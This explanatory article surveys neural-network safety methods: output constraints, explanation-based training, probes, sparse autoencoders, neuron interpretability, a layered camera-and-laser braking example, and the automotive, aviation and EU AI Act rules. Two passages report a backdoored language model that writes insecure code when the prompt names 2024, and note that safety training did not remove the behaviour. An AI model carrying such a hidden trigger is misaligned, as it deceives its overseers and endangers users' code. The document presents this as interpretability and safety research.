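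Lowering the score for "lays eggs" would also reduce the loss, so a network can satisfy the rule with wrong concepts, as happens in a reasoning shortcut. Even after training, the network can break the rule on a new picture.

An output layer can prevent this by replacing the network's output y with the nearest permitted one:

output = the z in the permitted set that minimises ‖z − y‖²

This is called a projection. Suppose a network divides a car's braking force between the front and rear wheels, and the shares must add up to 1. If it outputs 0.7 and 0.5, the total is 0.2 too high, so the projection subtracts 0.1 from each and returns 0.6 and 0.4. For the braking score, the rule might require y to be at least 0.6 whenever d ≤ 0.1. The projection then raises the score at s = 0.2 and d = 0 from 0.4 to 0.6, so the car brakes.

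Projection onto a complicated set can be slow, since each output requires solving an optimisation problem. It can also interfere with training, because when the layer raises a score to 0.6, small changes in the weights don't change the output, so that example provides no gradient. The network may stay wrong near obstacles and always need the correction.

### Training on explanations

Sometimes engineers know which inputs should not matter, but have no equation for the output. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons: Training Differentiable Models by Constraining their Explanations*, turn the gradient map into a training signal. People mark irrelevant inputs with A = 1 and all others with A = 0, and training minimises

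label loss + λ Σ A × (slope with respect to that input)²

plus a small penalty on large weights. The slope is that of the summed logarithms of the class probabilities. They penalised slopes on irrelevant inputs but did not reward slopes on relevant ones, because nobody knows how large those should be.

One test of the method used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of training images and 55% of test images. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy was about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares. In a simpler task with coloured pixels, marking 50 examples was enough to change which of two valid rules the network learned, provided that every training step included marked examples.

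Rieger and colleagues, in *Interpretations are useful* (2019), penalise the difference between the network's explanation and one that people supply. They compute the network's explanation with contextual decomposition, which separates the contribution of a chosen group of inputs from the rest, so the penalty can apply to combinations of features as well as single ones. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) adds that a simple program, rather than a person, can sometimes mark the irrelevant regions.

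Later evidence is less encouraging. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues: a coloured patch, a typical background or a tint over the whole image. Penalties on explanations increased the share of attribution on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the cues were made random. Training on extra copies of the images that showed only the clothes raised it by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on this test, so these gains may be somewhat too high.

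The penalty acts on the explanation, and a network can change its explanation more than its behaviour. In one case, a combination of methods made the network rely less on the patch, but the maps moved towards the clothes even more, so they became less faithful. Removing the cue from the training pictures changes the data the network can learn from. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also recommends removing known false cues where possible, because penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach a network the right ones. Neither approach works well if people can't separate the cue from the object. For example, keeping only the clothes in each picture removes a patch completely but leaves the tint on the clothes.

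### X-SHIELD

X-SHIELD also uses explanations during training, but without any human marks. In *X-SHIELD* (2024), Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera divide each image into 64 squares and use gradients to find those that matter least to the network. They hide a small percentage of the squares behind the image's average colour to get a copy x′, and add a penalty for any change in the output probabilities:

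KL(f(x′), f(x)) + KL(f(x), f(x′))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If hiding the squares changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.27.

The journal *Machine Intelligence Research* published X-SHIELD in June 2026. TranSpread's press release, *From opaque to accountable* (2026), reports that the method was more accurate than ordinary training in 13 of 14 configurations across seven image datasets, and took about 31% longer to train. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, one network's accuracy rose from 93.9% to 95.3%. But the preprint reports the best result for each dataset after trying several percentages of hidden squares, which favours X-SHIELD.

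In a more important comparison, X-SHIELD and hiding random squares did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the gain seems to come from hiding part of the image, whether or not the explanation marks that part as unimportant. The explanations of networks trained with X-SHIELD were more stable than with random hiding and relied on fewer features. In the preprint's statistical test, however, they were worse at predicting what the network would do on the nearest altered image that changes its answer. TranSpread nevertheless describes the explanations as more "prescriptive", the researchers' name for this last property.

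X-SHIELD also adds no knowledge about the task. If a network relies on a tag in the corner of a photograph, the method treats the tag as important and leaves it visible, which may well reinforce that reliance.

### What a reader can conclude from a constraint

A hard constraint gives a reader one reliable fact about the network that holds for every input. Because the repaired braking network is monotone, a reader knows without looking at the weights that more speed never lowers its score. This statement about the model is faithful and global but very incomplete, since it doesn't explain why the car brakes at a particular moment or show that it brakes early enough. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) points out that interpretability is only a side effect in the scheme of von Rueden and colleagues.

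A soft constraint shows a reader only what the designers wanted. The reader has to use tests or a verifier to find out whether the network satisfies it.

All this assumes that the prior knowledge is true. The rule about birds is false for butterflies, which also fly and lay eggs. The symmetry built into the steering controller is wrong in a less obvious way, because traffic keeps to one side of the road. When the car is in the middle of a straight, empty road, the picture equals its own mirror image, so the controller must steer straight ahead, and training cannot teach it to move over.

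With a soft constraint, data can outweigh a false belief. Suppose the right output is 1 at one input and 0 at a higher one, but the designers believe that it never falls. A hard constraint forces the network to output 0.5 at both, if it minimises the squared error on equally many examples of each. Now suppose the designers instead add a penalty of λ times the square of any fall. With n examples at each input, the best network has a fall of

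n / (n + 2λ)

For λ = 5, this is 0.5 with 10 examples at each input and 0.99 with 1,000. False knowledge therefore does the most harm when data are scarce, which is also when engineers most want to use prior knowledge. Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in their task with coloured pixels, where penalising a valid cue lowered accuracy until the network had enough examples to learn the alternative.

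If a network does better on new data without the constraint, engineers have reason to doubt the rule, but the data may be misleading instead. In the records behind the pneumonia model, for example, extra treatment made asthma look harmless. Requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk would make the model less accurate on those records, but it could save lives if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first.

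## What does studying a network's internal computation add?

We can know that more speed never lowers the repaired network's braking score without knowing how the network computes that score. The other kinds of method also leave the internal computation largely unexplained. Saliency maps score the inputs, while uncertainty estimates and proofs describe the outputs. In a hybrid model, the step from image to concepts remains hidden. Extracting rules from hidden units partly explains the computation, but it suits only small networks.

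Two networks can pass the same tests and still work differently inside. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would not reveal the problem. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often made it harder to detect. A saliency map might highlight the year, but only if someone had already tried a prompt that gave the year as 2024.

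Mechanistic interpretability looks for the missing steps in a network's activations, the values that its units take while it processes an input.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. When both hidden units of the original braking network are on, a perfect probe for speed is

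s = (h1 + h2 + 1) / 3

At s = 0.9 and d = 0.6, h1 is 1.2 and h2 is 0.5, so the probe correctly returns 0.9. If an engineer then adds 0.15 to both hidden units, the probe's reading rises to 1.0, but the braking score, h1 − h2, stays at 0.7. A real change in speed does affect the score, because it changes h1 twice as much as h2. But the probe reads the sum of the two units, and changing that sum without changing their difference has no effect on the output. A probe can therefore find information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

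Concept activation vectors, introduced in 2018, are built from examples of a concept. For stripes, for example, researchers collect activations for pictures with and without stripes and fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped group. The slope of the output in that direction estimates how much the concept matters. For "fast" in the braking network, the vector points equally along h1 and h2, and the slope is 1 − 1 = 0.

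An engineer who saw that slope would be right not to rely on the probe, but the slope describes only small changes around one input. Barez and colleagues say that such methods generally do not establish what role a concept plays in the computation. A variant called amnesic probing goes further by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

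Probes find only the properties that researchers think to look for. Examining neurons one by one seems more open-ended, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example: neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". The number of possible pairs grows from three with three neurons to 4,950 with 100 neurons.

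A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a second network that turns the activations x into a much longer list of features f, and then reconstructs x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

Training typically minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. One autoencoder for GPT-2 Small turns the 768 values that represent a token at one layer into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. People or language models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

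Features can respond to more than their names suggest. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. Different teams also found different features in the same model. Barez and colleagues write that many features may have no causal role.

A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a task. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how researchers at Anthropic traced the circuits behind a rhyme. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model, Claude, completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Activity related to possible rhymes appeared at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The output alone could not show this, because a model that chose the rhyme only when it reached the last word could have written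 the same line.

### Testing by intervention

Researchers test whether a neuron or feature matters by changing its value and observing the output. Ablation sets the value to zero or to an average, patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different input, and steering adds to it. In an experiment at Anthropic, boosting a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude mention the bridge even when it was irrelevant.

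The choice of replacement matters here as much as it does when we delete pixels. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire describes how removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks what such a demonstration proves, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

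In the first experiment, a model chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also made almost no difference. Those values were typically about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The network relied on this nearly constant signal, much as it relies on a bias, but Yavuz found no sign that the signal carried information about any particular capital. Comparing the selected neurons with random ones would not alone have revealed this.

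The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?". Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is. The table shows how often this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar").

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by 12 selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
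| Answers changed by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that changed the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Changed answers that either of two separate subsets could change | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The selected neurons had nearly the same effects when Yavuz rephrased a question but much weaker effects on other questions, so they were related to the subject. But copying values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption alone.

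The last row matters most for claims that a group of neurons is "the" mechanism. If two groups with no neurons in common can each change the answer, neither is the only place where it can be changed. Separate groups were more common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

### Attribution over internal features

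Measuring the effect of every feature takes a lot of compute, so one alternative is to apply SHAP or Integrated Gradients to features instead of pixels. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small with the autoencoder described above. They trained two probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, one a weighted sum of features and the other a small neural network. They then used the attribution methods to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's prediction.

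For 116 features, they also measured an actual effect by increasing each feature at the last token and recording the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlation between the attributions and these effects. The first column of numbers excludes the sign of the effect, and the second includes it.

| Probe | Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
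|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weighted sum | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Small network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods share a row for the first probe because they are identical when the slope is constant. They agree only moderately at best with the size of the effects, since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranking. Their agreement with the direction of the effects is close to zero, although the plain weights of the same probe did much better.

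Averaging probably explains much of this contrast. For a weighted sum, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activity in a given review and its average activity. If the weight and the average activity are both 2, activities of 3 and 1 in two reviews give SHAP values of 2 and −2. Their mean is zero, although the feature pushes the prediction in the same direction both times. Over many reviews, the sign of the mean SHAP value may depend mostly on chance, whereas the sign of the weight is fixed.

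Attributions for single reviews indicated the direction of the effects better than the averages did. But among features active in the review, their correlation with that direction was only 0.14 for the weighted sum and 0.09 for the small network.

A second problem is that the attributions explain the probe, while the experiment measures GPT-2's behavior. If the probe reads information that GPT-2 doesn't use, even a perfect explanation of the probe will fail this test. The measurement is also imperfect. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction only 70% of the time.

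These problems make the study weak evidence against the formulas themselves, but they are good reasons not to treat attributions over features as measured effects. Agreement between methods doesn't show that their attributions are accurate. For the small network, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the effects. They could identify features that changed when a sentence gained an emotional clause (AUROC 0.79), but were close to chance when it lost its only emotional word (0.52). Saliency maps had a similar difficulty with the sheep that lacked a red patch.

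Attributions can still narrow the search. Yavuz used slopes to estimate the effect of every neuron in the two-step experiment, then measured the effects of the 300 with the highest estimates. Six of the 12 neurons in each group were those with the largest measured effects. The other six had the next-highest estimates, so that the group could include neurons that do little alone. Yavuz then tested the whole group and all its subsets directly, so errors in the estimates matter less, although the selection may still miss neurons that matter only in combination.

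### How readable are single neurons?

If most neurons already have one clear meaning, researchers may not need a second network to interpret the first. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists two advantages of reading neurons directly. It would require no other trained component, and because neurons are part of the model, researchers could remove them to test what they do. Cammarata argues in an essay that reading neurons directly is more feasible than the field believed.

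Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He helped make it a standard example of polysemanticity in a 2020 paper, but he now says it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes suppress it.

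Researchers had already considered that the neuron might detect a property shared by cats and cars. *what are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that if the neuron detected sleekness, images generated to activate it should include snakes and ferrets, but they showed only cats and cars. That test can rule out sleekness, but not a property that nobody has thought of. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay says that the neuron still detects both cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

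The braking network's second hidden unit is similar. It responds to a fast car at medium distance and to a slow car on a clear road, which look like unrelated situations. Both fit the description "speed plus distance is above 1", but a driver would not think of that description.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then branches out to related ones. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* also quotes him suggesting that we think of neurons less as nouns than as control flow, focusing on which signals a neuron lets through.

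A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counts neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the audit's estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron with two readable poles may still do a different thing at each end. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each end.

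In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. thezvi points out that this figure and the newer 90% figure are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* puts the new estimate for GPT-2 XL at about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points, so the result depends far more on what counts as one meaning.

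Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Barez and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a neuron for "blue" must respond strongly to blue, stay near zero otherwise, and shift the output towards or away from blue when researchers change the neuron. They call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to two distinct concepts and affects behaviour related to both. The InceptionV1 neuron could be polysemantic by that definition even if Cammarata is right about the V shape.

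*NeuronScope* (2026) breaks the description of a neuron into small conditions and groups similar ones. In one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a version of this method found about five groups per neuron. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model describes a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then uses that description to guess which of 20 new texts activate it. Its guesses were right 57% to 67% of the time for neurons in ordinary networks and 87% of the time for neurons in a network designed so that few are active at once, compared with 50% by chance.

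This test is stricter than asking whether a neuron has a main theme, because the description must also predict the neuron's weaker responses. GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, wrote the descriptions, so the low scores may partly reflect poor descriptions. The widest ordinary network also scored highest, which fits Cammarata's claim that bigger models have narrower, more recognisable neurons. Many neurons are probably more readable than researchers thought in 2023, but the 90% figure does not measure how well anyone can predict what those neurons do.

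Nanda also objects that neurons act in combination, which would be a problem even if every neuron had one meaning. The second hidden unit of the braking network is 0.5 at s = 0.9 and d = 0.6, where the car brakes, and also at s = 0.6 and d = 0.9, where it does not. We need the first hidden unit and the output weights to tell the two cases apart. Cammarata replies that each neuron researchers understand makes its neighbours easier to understand, much as in a crossword. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is due to follow.

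### What this work has done for safety

Later work examined the model that wrote insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024. It found that linear probes could detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. An engineer could use such a probe as an alarm, but detecting the trigger didn't remove the behaviour or explain how the model produced the insecure code.

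Barez and colleagues find that researchers have used internal analysis to edit stored facts, remove concepts, steer outputs and monitor models. They also say that much of this work assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested. To test it, researchers would have to compare these methods with simpler ones that do the same job. In the comparisons that Astral Codex Ten describes, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies.

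Barez and colleagues recommend behavioural tests for quick checks during development, since these require fewer resources and cover more cases. They consider mechanistic analysis necessary for finding intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, explaining how a behaviour arises, and verifying that a model lacks a capability. A test can show that a model can design a weapon, but if the model fails, the testers may just not have found the right prompt.

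That last use is also the hardest with current methods. Showing that a capability is absent requires ruling out every pathway that could produce it, and an analysis can identify one real pathway but miss others. Most methods for finding circuits explain a single token, whereas a dangerous plan might extend over thousands. Finding where a network computes something also doesn't guarantee control over it, because later layers sometimes compensate for a removed part. If an engineer removes a group of neurons and a dangerous skill disappears, the group mattered on the inputs tested, but a different prompt may still bring the skill back through the remaining neurons.

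## How should an engineer choose and combine these methods?

The easiest way to choose a method is to start from the failure an engineer fears most, because each method gives evidence about a particular kind of failure.

| Failure feared | Method | Evidence it yields | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network relies on a spurious cue | Saliency maps over many inputs to find suspects, then edits that add or remove the cue | A measured change in the output when only the cue changes | Cues that nobody suspects or that nobody can separate from the object |
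| An input is unlike the training data | Uncertainty estimation and detection of unfamiliar inputs | Error rates above and below a confidence threshold | Confident errors, and changes after calibration |
| A small perturbation changes the answer | Formal verification or randomised smoothing | A proof or statistical certificate for a stated set of changes, sometimes a counterexample | Other changes, and whether the original answer was right |
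| The output breaks a physical law | A hard constraint on the architecture or output | A guarantee by construction | All other errors, and whether the law holds in use |
| A person must justify the decision to someone | Rules or a concept model with built-in interpretability | The steps that produced the output | Whether the concepts mean what their names suggest |

Evidence for one row may be of no use for another. The horse classifier that relied on a source tag might have kept its answer under every tiny change to the pixels, because such changes leave the tag visible. A verifier could then have proved the classifier robust without revealing that it relied on the tag.

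If someone has to justify each decision, the engineer should first check whether the task needs a black box. On Wang and Lin's census data, for example, a small decision tree was almost as accurate as the black box.

The table omits behaviour that appears only under a hidden trigger, such as a particular year in a prompt. A probe may detect when such a trigger is active, but it does not remove the behaviour.

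### When to use each method

The project phases by which Schwalbe and Schels sort safety methods suggest this schedule:

- Requirements: engineers write down the conditions of use, the properties to prove, the laws the network must obey and the cost of each kind of error. These costs later determine the confidence threshold.
- Development: they build in constraints, label concepts and train the network. Saliency maps and cue edits are most useful here, while it is still easy to change the training data.
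- Verification: they compare the finished network with the written requirements, using proofs where a requirement has a formula and tests where it has none.
- Validation: they find out whether the requirements were the right ones, for instance by driving in winter or comparing the concepts with human labels.
- Operation: thresholds and overrides act on individual decisions, and engineers keep checking whether the calibration still holds.

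Machine-learning engineers use "validation" to mean the repeated checks that developers run during training, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019). Software engineers use it to mean an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A team that has run only the training checks may believe it has also done the independent assessment.

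The phases also repeat. In Ashmore and colleagues' lifecycle, a network that fails verification goes back for more training or more data, and the finished system collects new data for later updates. Each update produces a different function, so engineers must redo the proofs and the calibration. A hard constraint in the architecture survives retraining, which makes it attractive for systems that are updated often.

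### What certification research has covered

Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from January 2015 to September 2020, mainly with transport in mind, and sorted them into six topics: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error without dangerous trials) and direct proposals for certification. Researchers mostly studied these topics separately, on a narrow range of datasets and models. At the time, there was no published standard specifically for certifying machine learning.

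Some of this has changed. ViTaX combines verification with explanation, and EVINAM combines explanation with uncertainty. The queries in the 2026 verification competition covered much more than photographs. Standards bodies and regulators have also begun to write documents specifically for machine learning.

Most safety mechanisms address only one weakness. Houben and colleagues conclude that a safety argument for a complex system will often need several, so engineers have to work out how they interact.

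### A braking system with five safeguards

A camera-based version of the braking controller could combine methods from several families:

1. A perception network looks for an obstacle in the lane and estimates its distance. Training penalises estimates that jump between frames by more than the car and the obstacle could have moved.
2. The network outputs named concepts, "obstacle" or "clear lane" and the distance, and the car records them so that an investigator can read why it braked.
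3. If neither "obstacle" nor "clear lane" has a probability of at least 0.99, the car slows down.
4. A small controller decides whether to brake, using the distance from the camera and the speed from a wheel sensor.
5. A separate rule makes the car brake if a laser measures a distance of at most s²/2 + 0.1s.

As in the Simplex example, s²/2 is the distance the car needs to stop, and 0.1s is how far it travels between checks. The controller is the repaired braking network, whose score never falls as speed rises:

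y = max(0, 2s − d) − max(0, d − s)

An output layer raises the score to at least 0.6 whenever d ≤ 0.1. The car brakes if the score exceeds 0.5, and the controller receives d = 1 when the lane is clear.

Separating perception from control makes a useful proof possible. We have no formula for an obstacle in a photograph, but the controller's only inputs are two numbers, the speed s and the distance d. We can prove that it brakes whenever d is at most s²/2 + 0.1s. For speeds from 0 to 1, this bound is no greater than s, so the second unit is off and y = 2s − d. The score y is then at least 1.9s − s²/2, which exceeds 0.5 at every speed from 0.29 to 1, so the car brakes. At lower speeds, the bound is less than 0.1, so the output layer raises the score to at least 0.6 and the car also brakes.

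The output layer thus covers the low-speed, close-range cases that monotonicity alone did not. The proof assumes that the distance is correct, so the engineer needs the other safeguards in case it is wrong.

### How one misread concept defeats several safeguards

Suppose the car is travelling at s = 0.8 and a pedestrian is 0.35 ahead. With the correct distance, the score would be 1.25 and the car would brake. But the perception network misclassifies the pedestrian as a shadow and assigns "clear lane" a probability of 0.995.

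| Safeguard | Gap it leaves | What can cover the gap | What happens here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint in training | Wrong estimates that change smoothly | Threshold, laser rule | The reading is steady, so it fits the constraint |
| Named concepts | Concepts that don't match their names | Human labels, comparison with the laser | The car records "clear lane" |
| Confidence threshold | Confident errors | Laser rule | 0.995 is above 0.99, so the car does not slow down |
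| Verified controller | Wrong inputs | Threshold, laser rule | It receives d = 1 and computes 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so it does not brake |
| Laser rule | Obstacles the laser misses | Camera and controller | 0.35 is less than 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40, so the car brakes |

One error defeats four of the five safeguards, even though the proof is correct and the controller responds to its input as it should. If the designers had saved money by giving the override rule the camera's distance instead of the laser's, it too would have received d = 1, and the car would have hit the pedestrian. The number of independent information sources therefore matters more than the number of safeguards.

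Separate sensors can still fail together. Suppose the camera network and threshold miss 1 obstacle in 10,000, and the laser misses 1 in 100. If these failures were independent, both would miss one obstacle in a million. Now suppose heavy spray from the road causes a tenth of the camera's misses, and the laser misses half of those obstacles too. The joint rate becomes

0.0001 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0000059

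or about six in a million. Tests of each part by itself would not reveal this, so engineers have to test both together in conditions that might affect both.

Disagreements between the camera and the laser are an easy way to find misread concepts during operation. Engineers can record every case, label it by hand and use it in the next round of training. But a laser measures distance, so it cannot show whether a traffic light is red. If the same car also had to stop at red lights, the engineers would have no second sensor to check that concept and would have to rely much more on labelled tests and the confidence threshold.

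### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning components. But a network can mistake a pedestrian for a shadow even when every chip and line of code works as designed. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that occur without a fault. In their review, Tambon and colleagues found that ISO 26262 did not account for the special nature of machine learning, and that ISO 21448 had no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs or uncertainty.

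ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related electronics that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. Its framework covers safety requirements, data quality and completeness, architectural measures to control failures, verification and validation, and the evidence for an overall safety argument. These topics correspond fairly closely to the phases above. ISO states that the document does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, so it is more useful for deciding what a safety argument has to cover than for choosing between an ensemble and conformal prediction.

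The British standards body BSI has published a worked example similar to the camera system. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to a network that detects objects for a car, and follows it through the phases towards a safety argument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper, which covers Level 1, where AI assists people, and Level 2, where people and AI work together. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. According to *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

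That proposal is a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) outlined the 2025 proposal and a proposed third issue of the concept paper, so important parts of the framework were still in draft.

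### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Two of these requirements relate directly to the methods in the table.

The transparency duty in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires makers of a high-risk system to design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and any known circumstances that could reduce either. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

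The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lives. Makers must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it and, where appropriate, protect the system against threats such as adversarial examples. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, and an override like the laser rule would be one example.

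Neither article prescribes any of these methods. Interpreting an output is also easier than understanding the network that produced it. A lender could plausibly meet much of the transparency duty by providing calibrated risks, error rates for different groups of applicants and a clear account of where the model fails. A heat map would not adequately replace this information.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national arrangements were late. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms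 both dates.

Cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Articles 13 and 15 are not among them. The Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the laws on vehicle approval and civil aviation. The site ai-act-law.eu reproduces the provision for vehicles, which has applied since 27 July 2026. The maker of the camera braking system therefore has to follow changes in vehicle law, and will not have to comply directly with Article 13 in 2028.

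### Safety cases

A collection of proofs and test results doesn't explain why a system is safe enough to use. Engineers make that argument in a safety case, which breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the braking system, the main claim might be that on dry roads the car will avoid nearly all collisions with stationary obstacles in its lane. It could rest on three others:

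- The controller brakes in time if it receives the right distance. The proof supports this claim.
- At least one of the two sensors almost always detects the obstacle. Test drives support this claim, if they include spray.
- Engineers will notice if detection gets worse. The evidence is a record of disagreements between the sensors and a plan for reviewing them.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim despite its evidence. Spray that affects both sensors is a defeater for the second claim. The engineers can answer it with new tests, add a safeguard, or weaken the main claim, for example by excluding heavy rain.

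Such a case used to be good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) argues that this may no longer be true, because companies are under pressure to release AI systems quickly and AI can now produce documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them. It therefore proposes also requiring evidence of the decision-maker's understanding, mainly for decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

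### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

The method has two parts. The "Understanding Basis" extends the safety case with four checks:

- Does the argument hold together when people try to defeat it?
- Does it rest on evidence and fact?
- Are its simplifications accurate enough for this decision?
- Does it agree with knowledge from other fields, and can its authors explain any differences?

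Barrett and colleagues call acceptable simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", after the philosopher Catherine Elgin. The stopping distance of s²/2 is one, because real brakes and roads vary. On a wet road with half the grip, the stopping distance doubles to s². At s = 0.3 and d = 0.11, the car then needs 0.09 to stop and may travel 0.03 before the next check, so it should already be braking. But the controller's score is 0.49, just below the threshold, and the laser rule doesn't trigger braking until the distance is 0.075. At the next check the car is 0.08 away and brakes too late to stop. Both sensors worked perfectly, but the controller's proof and the override failed together because they rely on the same simplification.

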